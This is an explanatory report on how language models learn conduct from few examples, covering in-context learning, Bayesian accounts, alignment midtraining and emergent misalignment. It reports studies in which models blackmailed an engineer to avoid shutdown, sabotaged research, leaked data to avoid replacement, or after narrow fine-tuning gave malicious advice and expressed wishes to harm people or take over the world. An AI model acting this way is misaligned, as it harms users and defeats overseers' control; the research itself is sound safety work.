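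A record of past accuracy also would not have helped the waiter whose manager mistakenly scolded him for bringing tired parents the bill. The manager is usually right and really is the manager, so a waiter who weighs his sources would trust the scolding more than one from a stranger. To discover the mistake, he would have to ask the parents.

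## What experiments with examples in the prompt show

In-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt, is the closest existing thing to a machine that learns as quickly as a child. Researchers can use it to study how such a machine would respond to good, wrong and incomplete examples.

### How a prompt teaches a model

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the ability to learn from examples in the prompt to the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. It illustrates this with a prompt that pairs a few English words with their French translations and ends with "cheese", which the model should translate as "fromage". At first only models with around 100 billion parameters could learn this way, but far smaller ones now can.

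The model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, but each layer computes new numbers, called activations, for every word. The activations for later words depend on those for earlier ones, so the examples change what the model computes when it reaches the question. Ming Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, showed this directly in a small open model, Pythia-1B. After eight examples all labelled "cat", the model gave "dog" a probability of 4.8 percent for a description of a dog. Liu then replaced the activations in three of the model's sixteen layers with those from a run with correctly labelled examples. The probability rose to 43.1 percent, close to the 44.3 percent in the correctly labelled run, even though the prompt and weights had not changed.

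This learning is fast because it builds on what the model learned slowly in pretraining. The model learned French from an enormous amount of text, and the examples in the prompt only show that the user wants French. The model can also learn some things from the prompt that it hasn't seen before. The tasks in *CL-bench* (2026) come with background material that experts wrote or took from obscure sources. When the researchers removed this material from 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9 percent of them, so nearly all its success had depended on the material in the prompt.

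Models can also learn from their own attempts within a session. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, in which the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while frontier systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed. The comparison leaves out the levels Astra failed, but on some unfamiliar problems a model now needs no more experience than a person.

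### Guessing which task this is

One account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. During pretraining, a model meets a vast number of tasks and kinds of speaker, and the examples in a prompt are evidence about which of them it faces now. If c is one candidate and c′ is everything else, then

log odds of c after the examples = log prior odds of c + log [P(examples | c) / P(examples | c′)]

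A model's behaviour can change suddenly even when evidence accumulates steadily. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that it should speak as some unusual character, and each example doubles those odds. The probability is 3 percent after five examples, 51 percent after ten and 97 percent after fifteen.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found such S-shaped curves in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed it yes-or-no answers from characters it rarely adopts, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each example added less evidence than the one before, so in their equation the evidence grows with N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α is a constant fitted to the data. If α were 0.5, it would take 100 examples to supply ten times the evidence of the first. They also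 shifted the model's prior by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, and the curves moved as the equation predicts. The equation's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 across settings that they had held out from the fitting.

This makes a model's behaviour easier to predict, since a developer who has measured part of a curve can estimate where the sudden change will come. But the developer has to know which character to measure. The same account explains why long runs of bad examples in a prompt can weaken a model's safety training.

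Ming Liu argues that the Bayesian account is wrong. In six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, eight examples labelled "cat" cut accuracy on dogs to 12 percent or less, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the labels were balanced. In one of them, Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42 percent when seven labels were "cat" and one was "dog", and zero when all eight were "cat". But the Bayesian account can easily explain that drop, because one "dog" label contradicts the rule "always say cat". Without that label, the examples fit both this rule and the intended one, and the model settles on the wrong one.

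Liu's stronger evidence comes from examples labelled with a mixture of five meaningless words. Four models gave those words a combined probability of 42 to 67 percent, and gave "dog" less than 0.2 percent. Liu thinks a Bayesian learner would have ignored such uninformative labels. But it might equally have concluded that the task was to answer with a meaningless word, since all eight examples were labelled with one. The experiment doesn't show which account is right, but it does show that the models' priors strongly assume the labels in the examples are the only permitted answers.

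### Good conduct from three examples

After pretraining, a model only continues text, so developers usually fine-tune it to behave like an assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues (2023) skipped fine-tuning and instead gave models carefully written instructions and as few as three examples, the same ones for every question. With this prompt, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B did better on the researchers' tests than their fine-tuned versions.

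On the Bayesian reading, the models had already learned about many polite and helpful advisers in pretraining, and three examples were enough to pick one out. This kind of value learning would then need very little data, and a team could debate every word of it. But it works only if the model has already learned the right character. It is also unclear how firmly the model would keep to that character if a later part of the prompt pointed to a different one.

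In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked what kind of prior makes values easy to learn. They collected 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. People scored each action from 0 to 100 on morality and nine other scales, including honesty and fairness. Other people rated how similar the actions were. The researchers then gave a simple statistical learner a fixed table of similarities. In each of 1,000 rounds, the learner chose one of several actions and received roughly the score people had given that action. It learned from 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

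The tables came from 20 language models and matched people's similarity judgments to different degrees. Learners whose tables matched more closely did better on unseen actions. The closeness of the match correlated at 0.63 with the average morality score of a learner's choices and at −0.69 with the number of bad choices, meaning those that people scored below 50. The effect was weaker during learning, when learners with closer-matching tables made slightly more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these scored just below 50 and that the worst actions became rarer. In separate simulations, learners with more accurate tables also needed fewer rounds to find the best actions.

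In a control experiment, the learner's prior greatly affected how many bad choices it made. Over 1,000 rounds of learning about morality, it made about 38 bad choices when the prior came from people's own similarity ratings, and 594 when it came from a table based on the length of each description. This fits the theory that a learner with a good prior needs fewer examples. The better prior also reduced harm here, because the learner had to make each bad choice before it got feedback on it.

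Even so, 1,000 rounds on 25 actions is an average of 40 rounds per action, far more feedback than a child gets. Wynn and colleagues also gave the task to nine language models, with earlier choices and scores listed in the prompt. Most averaged fewer than one bad choice per run, and their scores correlated at only 0.1 with how human-like their similarity ratings were. These models had probably learned which actions people disapprove of long before they received any feedback, so they had little left to learn from the prompt.

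The scores were also averages over 20 people, so they measure common opinion. Learning one person's values from a few examples is harder when that person disagrees with most people, because the model's prior is then wrong. The results contain weak evidence of this. When the learner had to predict how difficult people found each action, which depends a lot on the person, human-like similarities didn't help with unseen actions.

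### Examples that contradict the prior

Researchers use a crude test to see whether a model follows the examples in its prompt or its prior when the two disagree. They swap the labels, so that every favourable film review in the prompt is marked "negative" and every hostile one "positive", then score the model's answers against the true labels. A model that follows its prior keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows the examples scores well below 50 percent.

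Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that larger models were more likely to follow examples with swapped labels. With 16 such examples of each kind, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent. A model that always followed the examples would have scored about 10 percent. The older GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing. Training on instructions made models less likely to follow the swapped labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 percent, but its instruction-trained version, Flan-PaLM, never did worse than guessing.

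More recent tests on small open models have produced conflicting results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Eight examples with swapped labels reduced LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy at classifying film reviews from 90.4 to 47.4 percent, and Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't learn reversed meanings from a prompt. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including one with 1.2 billion parameters, learned swapped labels on one group of tasks.

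The Bayesian account suggests a way to reconcile them. In Krishna Kumar's experiment, one swapped example lowered the model's accuracy on such tasks by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40, so accuracy might have fallen further with more examples. A model that gives the swapped answer half the time could be partway through updating towards it. Testing with more examples would show whether it was, and running the same test on the much larger frontier models of 2026 would show whether Wei's trend has continued.

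Neither behaviour is safer in general, because a model that is easy to correct with a few examples is also easy to mislead with a few. Fine-tuning may overcome a prior more easily than prompting does. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested whether models could tell if a set of directions led back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Models did badly with prompt examples alone and significantly better with fine-tuning.

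### Bad advice that spreads

A model shown swapped labels learns false answers to one kind of question, but bad examples can also change how it answers unrelated questions. Researchers first found this effect, called emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning, and examples in a prompt can also cause it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant giving reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. It gave harmful or otherwise badly misaligned answers 31 percent of the time after the financial advice and 32 percent after the sports advice. The rates hardly changed when the researchers left out questions that touched on money or danger. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, for example, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home.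 People who rated a sample of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them found similar rates.

The theorems about poisoning couldn't say whether a waiter told to hurry one table out would conclude that guests' wishes don't matter. Gemini drew something like that broader conclusion in nearly a third of its answers. It took very few examples:

| Bad examples in the prompt | Broadly bad answers after reckless financial advice | Broadly bad answers after false beliefs |
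| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| 48 | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 12.7% |

Two examples of reckless financial advice did as much damage as eight, and more than eight did less. The simplest Bayesian account predicts that damage should increase with the number of examples, because each one adds evidence for a reckless character. Gemini refused more often in the longer prompts, so it may have begun to resist the pattern. However, each column comes from a single set of examples, so the decline could be due to the particular examples added or to the length of the prompt.

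The effect also depended on how the advice was presented. When the same bad advice appeared as excerpts from documents, Gemini's rate of bad answers stayed below 1 percent. A reader can learn from a document that some people give terrible advice without concluding that they should answer the same way. The apparent source of the advice could matter too. When Liu and colleagues explicitly asked the model to continue the pattern, xAI's Grok 4.1 gave bad answers to 35 percent of questions if the financial advice appeared in its own earlier replies, but to only 1 percent if it came from a software tool. Gemini's results differed little between the two. Grok's difference resembles the preschoolers' habit of considering who is speaking, though the experiment doesn't show that Grok tracks which sources have been reliable.

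Other models varied widely. Grok's rate with the plain financial examples was 11 percent, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed a weak effect. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no bad answers in 32 tries per condition, though their true rates could still be as high as about 9 percent. So fast learning from examples doesn't have to spread bad conduct this way, and nobody could have predicted the spread in Gemini from its fast learning alone. When a fixed message from the developer labelled the examples as untrusted evidence, prompts that had produced bad answers from Gemini 40 to 56 percent of the time produced none in 105 tries each. The researchers didn't test this defence against attackers who adapt to it over several turns.

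### The same lesson in the prompt and in the weights

A model loses what it learned from a prompt, good or bad, once the prompt is gone, unless someone saves the lesson. Fine-tuning can make a lesson last, but a model fine-tuned on the same material may learn something different from it.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods using Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset described invented celebrities, such as a film director named Daphne Barrington. For some of them, the name always came before the description, and the model was tested on picking the name that matched a description from four options. It got nearly every question right with the whole dataset in the prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning on it, which is worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model tended to choose names it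 had seen at the end of a sentence in training, whatever the question.

A model might read in its prompt that guests who fold their napkins want the bill, and correctly say what guests who want the bill do. After fine-tuning on the same sentence, it might be able to repeat the sentence but not reverse it. So if a model learns a norm from a prompt and applies it sensibly in tests, a developer can't assume that fine-tuning on the same examples will produce the same behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues tested one model, now old, and mostly on invented facts, so conduct may generalize better or worse than those facts did.

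The prompt's advantage also has limits. In a larger dataset of about 110 categories with made-up names, the prompt helped with reversals and simple deductions. It barely helped when the model knew only which broader category something belonged to, as when someone learns that an unfamiliar animal is a bird and has to work out the rest. Alignment often needs this kind of inference, because a system in a new situation may know only roughly what kind of situation it is. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found a related weakness in models that had learned the layout of an abstract space from their prompt, which struggled to use it in a new task. Frontier models did better than open ones but still made errors.

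Lampinen and colleagues found a way to give fine-tuning more of the flexibility of learning from the prompt. They put the training data in a model's prompt, had the model write out what followed from it, including the reversed statements, and added this text to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as it had with the material in its prompt, and often better. Developers could do the same with a few examples of good conduct, and could read the model's inferences before training it on them. But a handful of examples could produce thousands of inferences, and someone would have to check them.

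## Fine-tuning experiments that try to teach good conduct with less data

Since 2023, developers have looked for ways to train good conduct into a model's weights with fewer examples. At first they relied on choosing the examples carefully. In 2026 several teams also gave models reasons and background documents, hoping the models would learn more from each example.

### A thousand good answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts paired with good answers. They took 750 of these pairs from forums and how-to sites and wrote most of the others themselves. Human raters then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. The raters judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, and tended to prefer them to those of a same-sized model trained on 52,000 examples.

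Zhou and colleagues explained this with their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. The 1,000 examples came to about 750,000 tokens, which one person could read in a working week.

The safety results were less encouraging. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it failed more often when the intent was implied. With only ten such prompts, the true rate of safe responses could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. Still, the failures suggest that a model can learn how to write a refusal before it can reliably recognize which requests to refuse.

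*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested the claim on tasks with right answers. About 100 examples were enough to teach a model the format, but its reasoning kept improving with thousands more. A small Llama model solved 14.7 percent of a set of school maths problems after training on LIMA's examples, and 46.5 percent after training on 1,000 maths examples. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84 percent of the time when it compared the two sets. A judge that goes by style can miss serious mistakes. This also weakens the original evidence for LIMA, which came mostly from people's preferences.

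A more precise version of the hypothesis has held up better. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model still has to learn by the length of the shortest program that, given the model, reaches a chosen score. In terms of learning theory, a short program corresponds to a rule that the prior already favours. They found that a program of 151 kilobytes could adapt a model to do well on some tasks, but that getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or even gigabytes. The tasks were maths, translation and following instructions, so the study doesn't show how long a program would be needed to make a model honest.

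*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, November 2026) separates form from substance more sharply. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on eight sums, all wrong but laid out correctly, then used reinforcement learning, with a program rewarding right answers to thousands of maths problems. The model scored 69.3 percent, compared with 60.7 percent when it started from correct worked solutions and 35 percent with no fine-tuning. It learned only the layout from the eight sums and learned the maths from the rewards. A program could give those rewards because every problem had a known answer. Nobody has an answer key for whether a waiter should hurry a table, so a model that has learned the form of good conduct from a few examples must get the substance from its prior or from more human judgements.

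### Adding reasons to the examples

Suppose the restaurant manager explains that the waiter shouldn't bring an unrequested bill because most guests dislike feeling hurried. The waiter can now work out that this reason doesn't apply to a family desperate to leave, even if he has never served one. The demonstrations alone were consistent with the rule "never bring the bill until they ask", but the manager's reason rules it out.

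Anthropic tested something similar after finding that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured misconduct in three such scenarios, where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. These scenarios are called honeypots because they tempt the model to do wrong. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across the three.

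| Extra training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The model resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| It resists them and gives its ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| It advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the roughly 10,000 examples in the second row removed less than a third of the misconduct, even though the model behaved well in every example. The researchers got the reasoning for the third row by adding instructions while Claude was writing its responses, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They deleted the instructions before training. In one example, the model considers altering performance data and concludes that this would be falsifying records.

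In the advice dataset, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model only gives advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, so it took about 28 times less data. Without the final rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, so nearly all the benefit came from the quality of the answers.

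Another advantage of the advice data is that it looks nothing like the test. Training on close copies of a test can stop the misbehaviour it measures without removing the cause. After training on the imitation honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The advice-trained version of Sonnet 4 also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

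These comparisons don't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The added instructions asked for honesty, openness and deference to people as well as careful thought, and any of these could have changed the responses in ways besides adding reasons. The 28-fold reduction is also measured in tokens, not human effort, and Claude wrote both datasets. Kutasov and colleagues add that three scenarios and one automated assessment can't rule out misconduct in other situations.

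de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a small independent test with a much simpler habit. They fine-tuned a model on maths solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it questions that had nothing to do with maths. It boxed 10.3 percent of its answers. When each training example also contained the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, the rate rose to 94.5 percent. But a sentence that merely called the question one of a larger set raised it to 62.5 percent, which is 62 percent of the gain. Other filler sentences did less, and the researchers can't explain why any of them helped.

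The sentence about boxes is also a policy rather than a reason. It specifies how far the rule extends, as if the waiter's manager had said "do this at every table". Much of the effect of giving reasons in larger experiments may also come from showing the model how far a rule extends. In two further tests, on concern for animals and resistance to being shut down, responses with a fuller rationale again produced stronger behaviour, though the comparison responses also included reasons, which were more practical.

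### Documents that settle what the examples mean

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first write a specification, or spec, which describes how a language model should behave and why. A second model turns the spec into a large and varied set of documents that discuss it. The researchers then train the first model on these documents, in the same way as in pretraining, before fine-tuning it on conversations that show the desired behaviour.

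In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specs that recommended the same cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, but for different reasons. One said that affordable things are better, and the other that American things are. They trained two copies of a small Llama model, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. Afterward, the copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

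This is the clearest experimental example of a prior determining what a learner learns from its examples. Someone who likes affordable things and someone who likes American things would choose the same cheeses, so on the Bayesian account, training on more conversations about cheese doesn't change the odds between the two values that the documents established.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on conduct, using a test in which the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may soon be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec explained why fear of being replaced can distort judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Combining the documents with fine-tuning reduced misconduct from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning without the documents, on responses that included written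 reasoning, reduced misconduct to 48 and 14 percent respectively.

The documents also reduced the number of conversations needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and on whether the conversations included reasoning. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached nearly zero misconduct without the documents, so in that setting the documents helped most when examples were scarce. The method requires fewer demonstrations and puts most of the human judgement into one short spec, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of text. The documents came to 41 million tokens, which one person would need about a year of full-time work to read.

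Explaining the values behind the rules helped Qwen2.5 apply them. With rules alone, the model misused its safety policies to justify harmful acts in 20 percent of cases. Adding explanations reduced this to 2 percent, while using the same space for more detailed rules reduced it to 12 percent.

Kutasov and colleagues found that fiction can shift a model's prior too. They suspect that a model in a honeypot takes the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and acts as AIs in stories do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training an experimental model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate run, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement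 learning aimed at harmlessness.

### Effects that faded

OpenAI had already reported a disappointing result in March 2026, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Its researchers used documents from Tice and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had reduced a smaller model's misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent, and part of the effect had survived further training. They trained one copy of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs behave well. They trained a second copy on as many documents in which AIs behave badly, and gave a third copy neither set. All three were then trained to reason, mostly on maths and code.

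On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. When the models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make misconduct more prominent to a model.

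OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, documents alone had far less effect than documents followed by demonstrations, so the two results are compatible. OpenAI's result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's, where training on stories worked when only general-purpose conversations followed it. Anthropic wrote its stories to fit a constitution and narrated the characters' decisions, and its later reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI's rewarded correct maths and code. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

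Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on conversations improved its results on every safety test, while fine-tuning on documents helped on most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts. The early models could list the desired traits before they reliably acted on them. When the researchers gave the model examples of asking for clarification of vague questions, it overgeneralized and began to ask for clarification even of "What is 1+1?".

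### A few examples against the handbook

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions in which the method fails. They invented a world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a Charter, which shares out work by fixed rules and ignores cost. Another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches lead to the same choice of crew.

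As in the cheese experiment, the model's behavior depended on which documents it had read. When the two approaches later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, followed the Charter 90 percent of the time after reading about the Charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time after reading about profit. The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2 percent, with ones that contradicted the documents. After this change, the Charter model followed the Charter only 13 percent of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time.

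The Bayesian account makes it less surprising that a tiny fraction of the data seems to have overcome 190 million tokens of documents. The other 8,028 assignments fit both motives equally well, so all the evidence that could separate the motives came from the 164. Even if each favoured profit by only 1.1 to 1, together they would favour it by about six million to 1. A learner that ignored them would be very hard to correct. The result is still a problem for developers, who can't guarantee that thousands of demonstrations contain no misjudged ones, such as the manager's mistaken scolding of the waiter.

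Asking the model about its values would also not have revealed the damage. In conversation, the answers of the Charter model trained with the 164 contrary examples reflected knowledge of the Charter and endorsed it about as often as those of the model trained without them. Some researchers instead try to forecast how training on values will generalise by examining a model's internals, as in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026).

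Baines and colleagues also asked whether documents can teach a rule that the fine-tuning examples don't demonstrate. This time every example followed the Charter, but the examples depended on only five of its seven clauses. GLM learned those five almost perfectly with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised GLM's compliance from 19 to 53 percent, and that of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, from 26 to 37 percent. Part of this gain came from demonstrations inside the documents, such as stories of a clerk applying one of these clauses to a case. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations with general descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank in both models.

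In a second setting, the researchers invented a programming language, "Python 4", and trained models on documents about eight of its rules. They then fine-tuned the models on code that demonstrated four of those rules. This reduced the largest model's use of the other four from about 75 to 50 percent, which surprised Baines and colleagues. The model may have taken the absence of those four rules from the code as evidence that they didn't apply, much as preschoolers conclude that a toy has no other functions when a teacher shows them only one.

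Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. In a Gemma 4 model, the documents about the Charter raised compliance by 34 percent after fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 percent after reinforcement learning on such assignments. When allowed to reason in writing, the model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

### How much of the original result survives

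The same team repeated the cheese experiment on six models. Documents praising American things might make a model more pro-American whatever it later learns about cheese. To separate this from the claim that documents change what the cheese examples teach, the researchers calculated

(documents and cheese) − (cheese only) − (documents only) + (neither)

where each term is how strongly the model expresses the value. The result is positive if documents and examples do more together than the sum of their separate effects. Of twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In the Llama model, the effect appeared for American values but not for affordability. Each result came from a single training run, and the team had to reconstruct some of the original materials, while Li and colleagues averaged over four runs. The experiment remains a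 good illustration of how a prior can decide a lesson, but other models may not show the effect reliably.

The reduction in misconduct held up better. Baines and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 with the documents and measured 6 percent misconduct, close to the original 5. When they replaced 2 percent of the fine-tuning examples with ones that violated the spec, misconduct rose to 31 percent, compared with 65 percent for a model without the documents. When they replaced 20 percent, the model with the documents was as bad as one that had never had any alignment training.

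Further training on harmless data can also weaken good conduct. de la Fuente and Conmy took the two Qwen3 models that Li's team had released and trained them further on ordinary questions. At its worst point, the model that had only been fine-tuned lost 88 percent of its improvement, while the one that had also been trained on background documents lost 39 percent. There was only one run per model, but the result suggests that training on background documents makes the improvement last longer.

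The experiments support adding reasons and documents to good demonstrations. Four teams, three of them at or connected with AI companies, found that this made the demonstrations more effective to some degree, and in the best cases it replaced more than nine-tenths of the examples. It is disputed whether the benefit extends to conduct that nobody demonstrated. Anthropic's honeypot results are encouraging because the constitution doesn't mention the scenarios. Although the Charter experiment used public methods that may be worse than the companies' own, its documents more than doubled one model's compliance with the undemonstrated clauses. But that model still broke them nearly half the time, and a developer who had tested only the five demonstrated clauses would have seen an almost perfect record.

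## Fine-tuning experiments in which narrow data changes conduct broadly

Nobody can test a model in every situation, so developers would like to read a small dataset and predict what a model will learn from it. Experiments since 2025 show that this is hard. Researchers fine-tuned models on a narrow set of examples, and the models' conduct changed in situations unrelated to those examples.

### Insecure code and old bird names

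Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole the assistant didn't mention. The model learned to do the same, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The experiment was the first known case of emergent misalignment.

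The best-known estimate is that this happened in 20 percent of answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that this figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked after seeing the answers, because they found them interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so training on code alone didn't produce the effect. In the other control, the assistant wrote insecure code because the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Those models didn't become broadly misaligned either.

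Other kinds of bad examples also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Incorrect answers on every subject caused misalignment, while correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

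In a later study, Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated bird names, and the model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. In one answer, mentioned in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), it said that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889.

Owain Evans, who worked on both studies, described a third experiment to Zershaaneh Qureshi of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in mid-2026. His team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about one person, such as his favourite soup and composer. Each fact fits many people, but together they fit Adolf Hitler. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data. A developer could read all 90 examples in a few minutes and find nothing wrong with any of them.

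### Why a broad change can be the simpler explanation

A Bayesian calculation shows how a learner could reach such conclusions. Suppose an honest assistant accidentally leaves a security hole in one program in a hundred, and a malicious one puts a hole in every program. Suppose also that, before fine-tuning, the model's odds that the assistant is malicious in general rather than honest are 1 to 10,000. Its odds that the assistant is malicious about Python and kind about everything else are 1 to 1,000,000, because hardly anyone in its pretraining text is like that.

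Each insecure program multiplies the odds of both kinds of malice, relative to honesty, by 100. After three programs, general malice is 100 times as likely as honesty, while malice confined to Python is only as likely as honesty. Another 5,997 programs would rule out the honest assistant, but general malice would remain 100 times as likely as the narrow kind, because both always write insecure code. If the user asks for insecure code, however, an honest assistant writes it too, so the example doesn't change the odds, which matches the control experiment.

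The numbers are invented, but Evans gives the same explanation without them. An assistant that sabotages Python code but is otherwise ethical would have "a very weird personality", so a generally bad assistant is more probable before fine-tuning. The bird-name result also fits this explanation, because pretraining text includes many nineteenth-century writers but few modern writers who are old-fashioned only about birds.

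Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning reaches the broadly misaligned solution more easily than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding and tests whether any of several learning-rate schedules leads to a narrower solution. None produced a model that learned the bad financial advice equally well and behaved much better elsewhere.

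Evans cautions that nobody has a full explanation, since networks can also memorise very specific habits. The arithmetic also predicts a much more thorough change than GPT-4o showed, as the model still answered most questions normally after 6,000 examples. A more sample-efficient learner might come closer to that prediction and change its character after a handful of examples.

### The persona selection model

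Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, develop this idea into a theory they call the persona selection model. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. To predict the effect of a training example, a developer should ask what sort of character would give that response to that request, because training makes the Assistant more like that character. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) similarly recommends asking what sort of person would excel at the training task.

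A developer who wants a model to keep its instructions secret could train it to say either that it doesn't know them or that it can't reveal them. The first reply is a lie, so the theory predicts that training the model to give it would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. The theory therefore favors the second reply. Marks and colleagues compare this to how children learn to bully when praised for bullying, but learn to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play.

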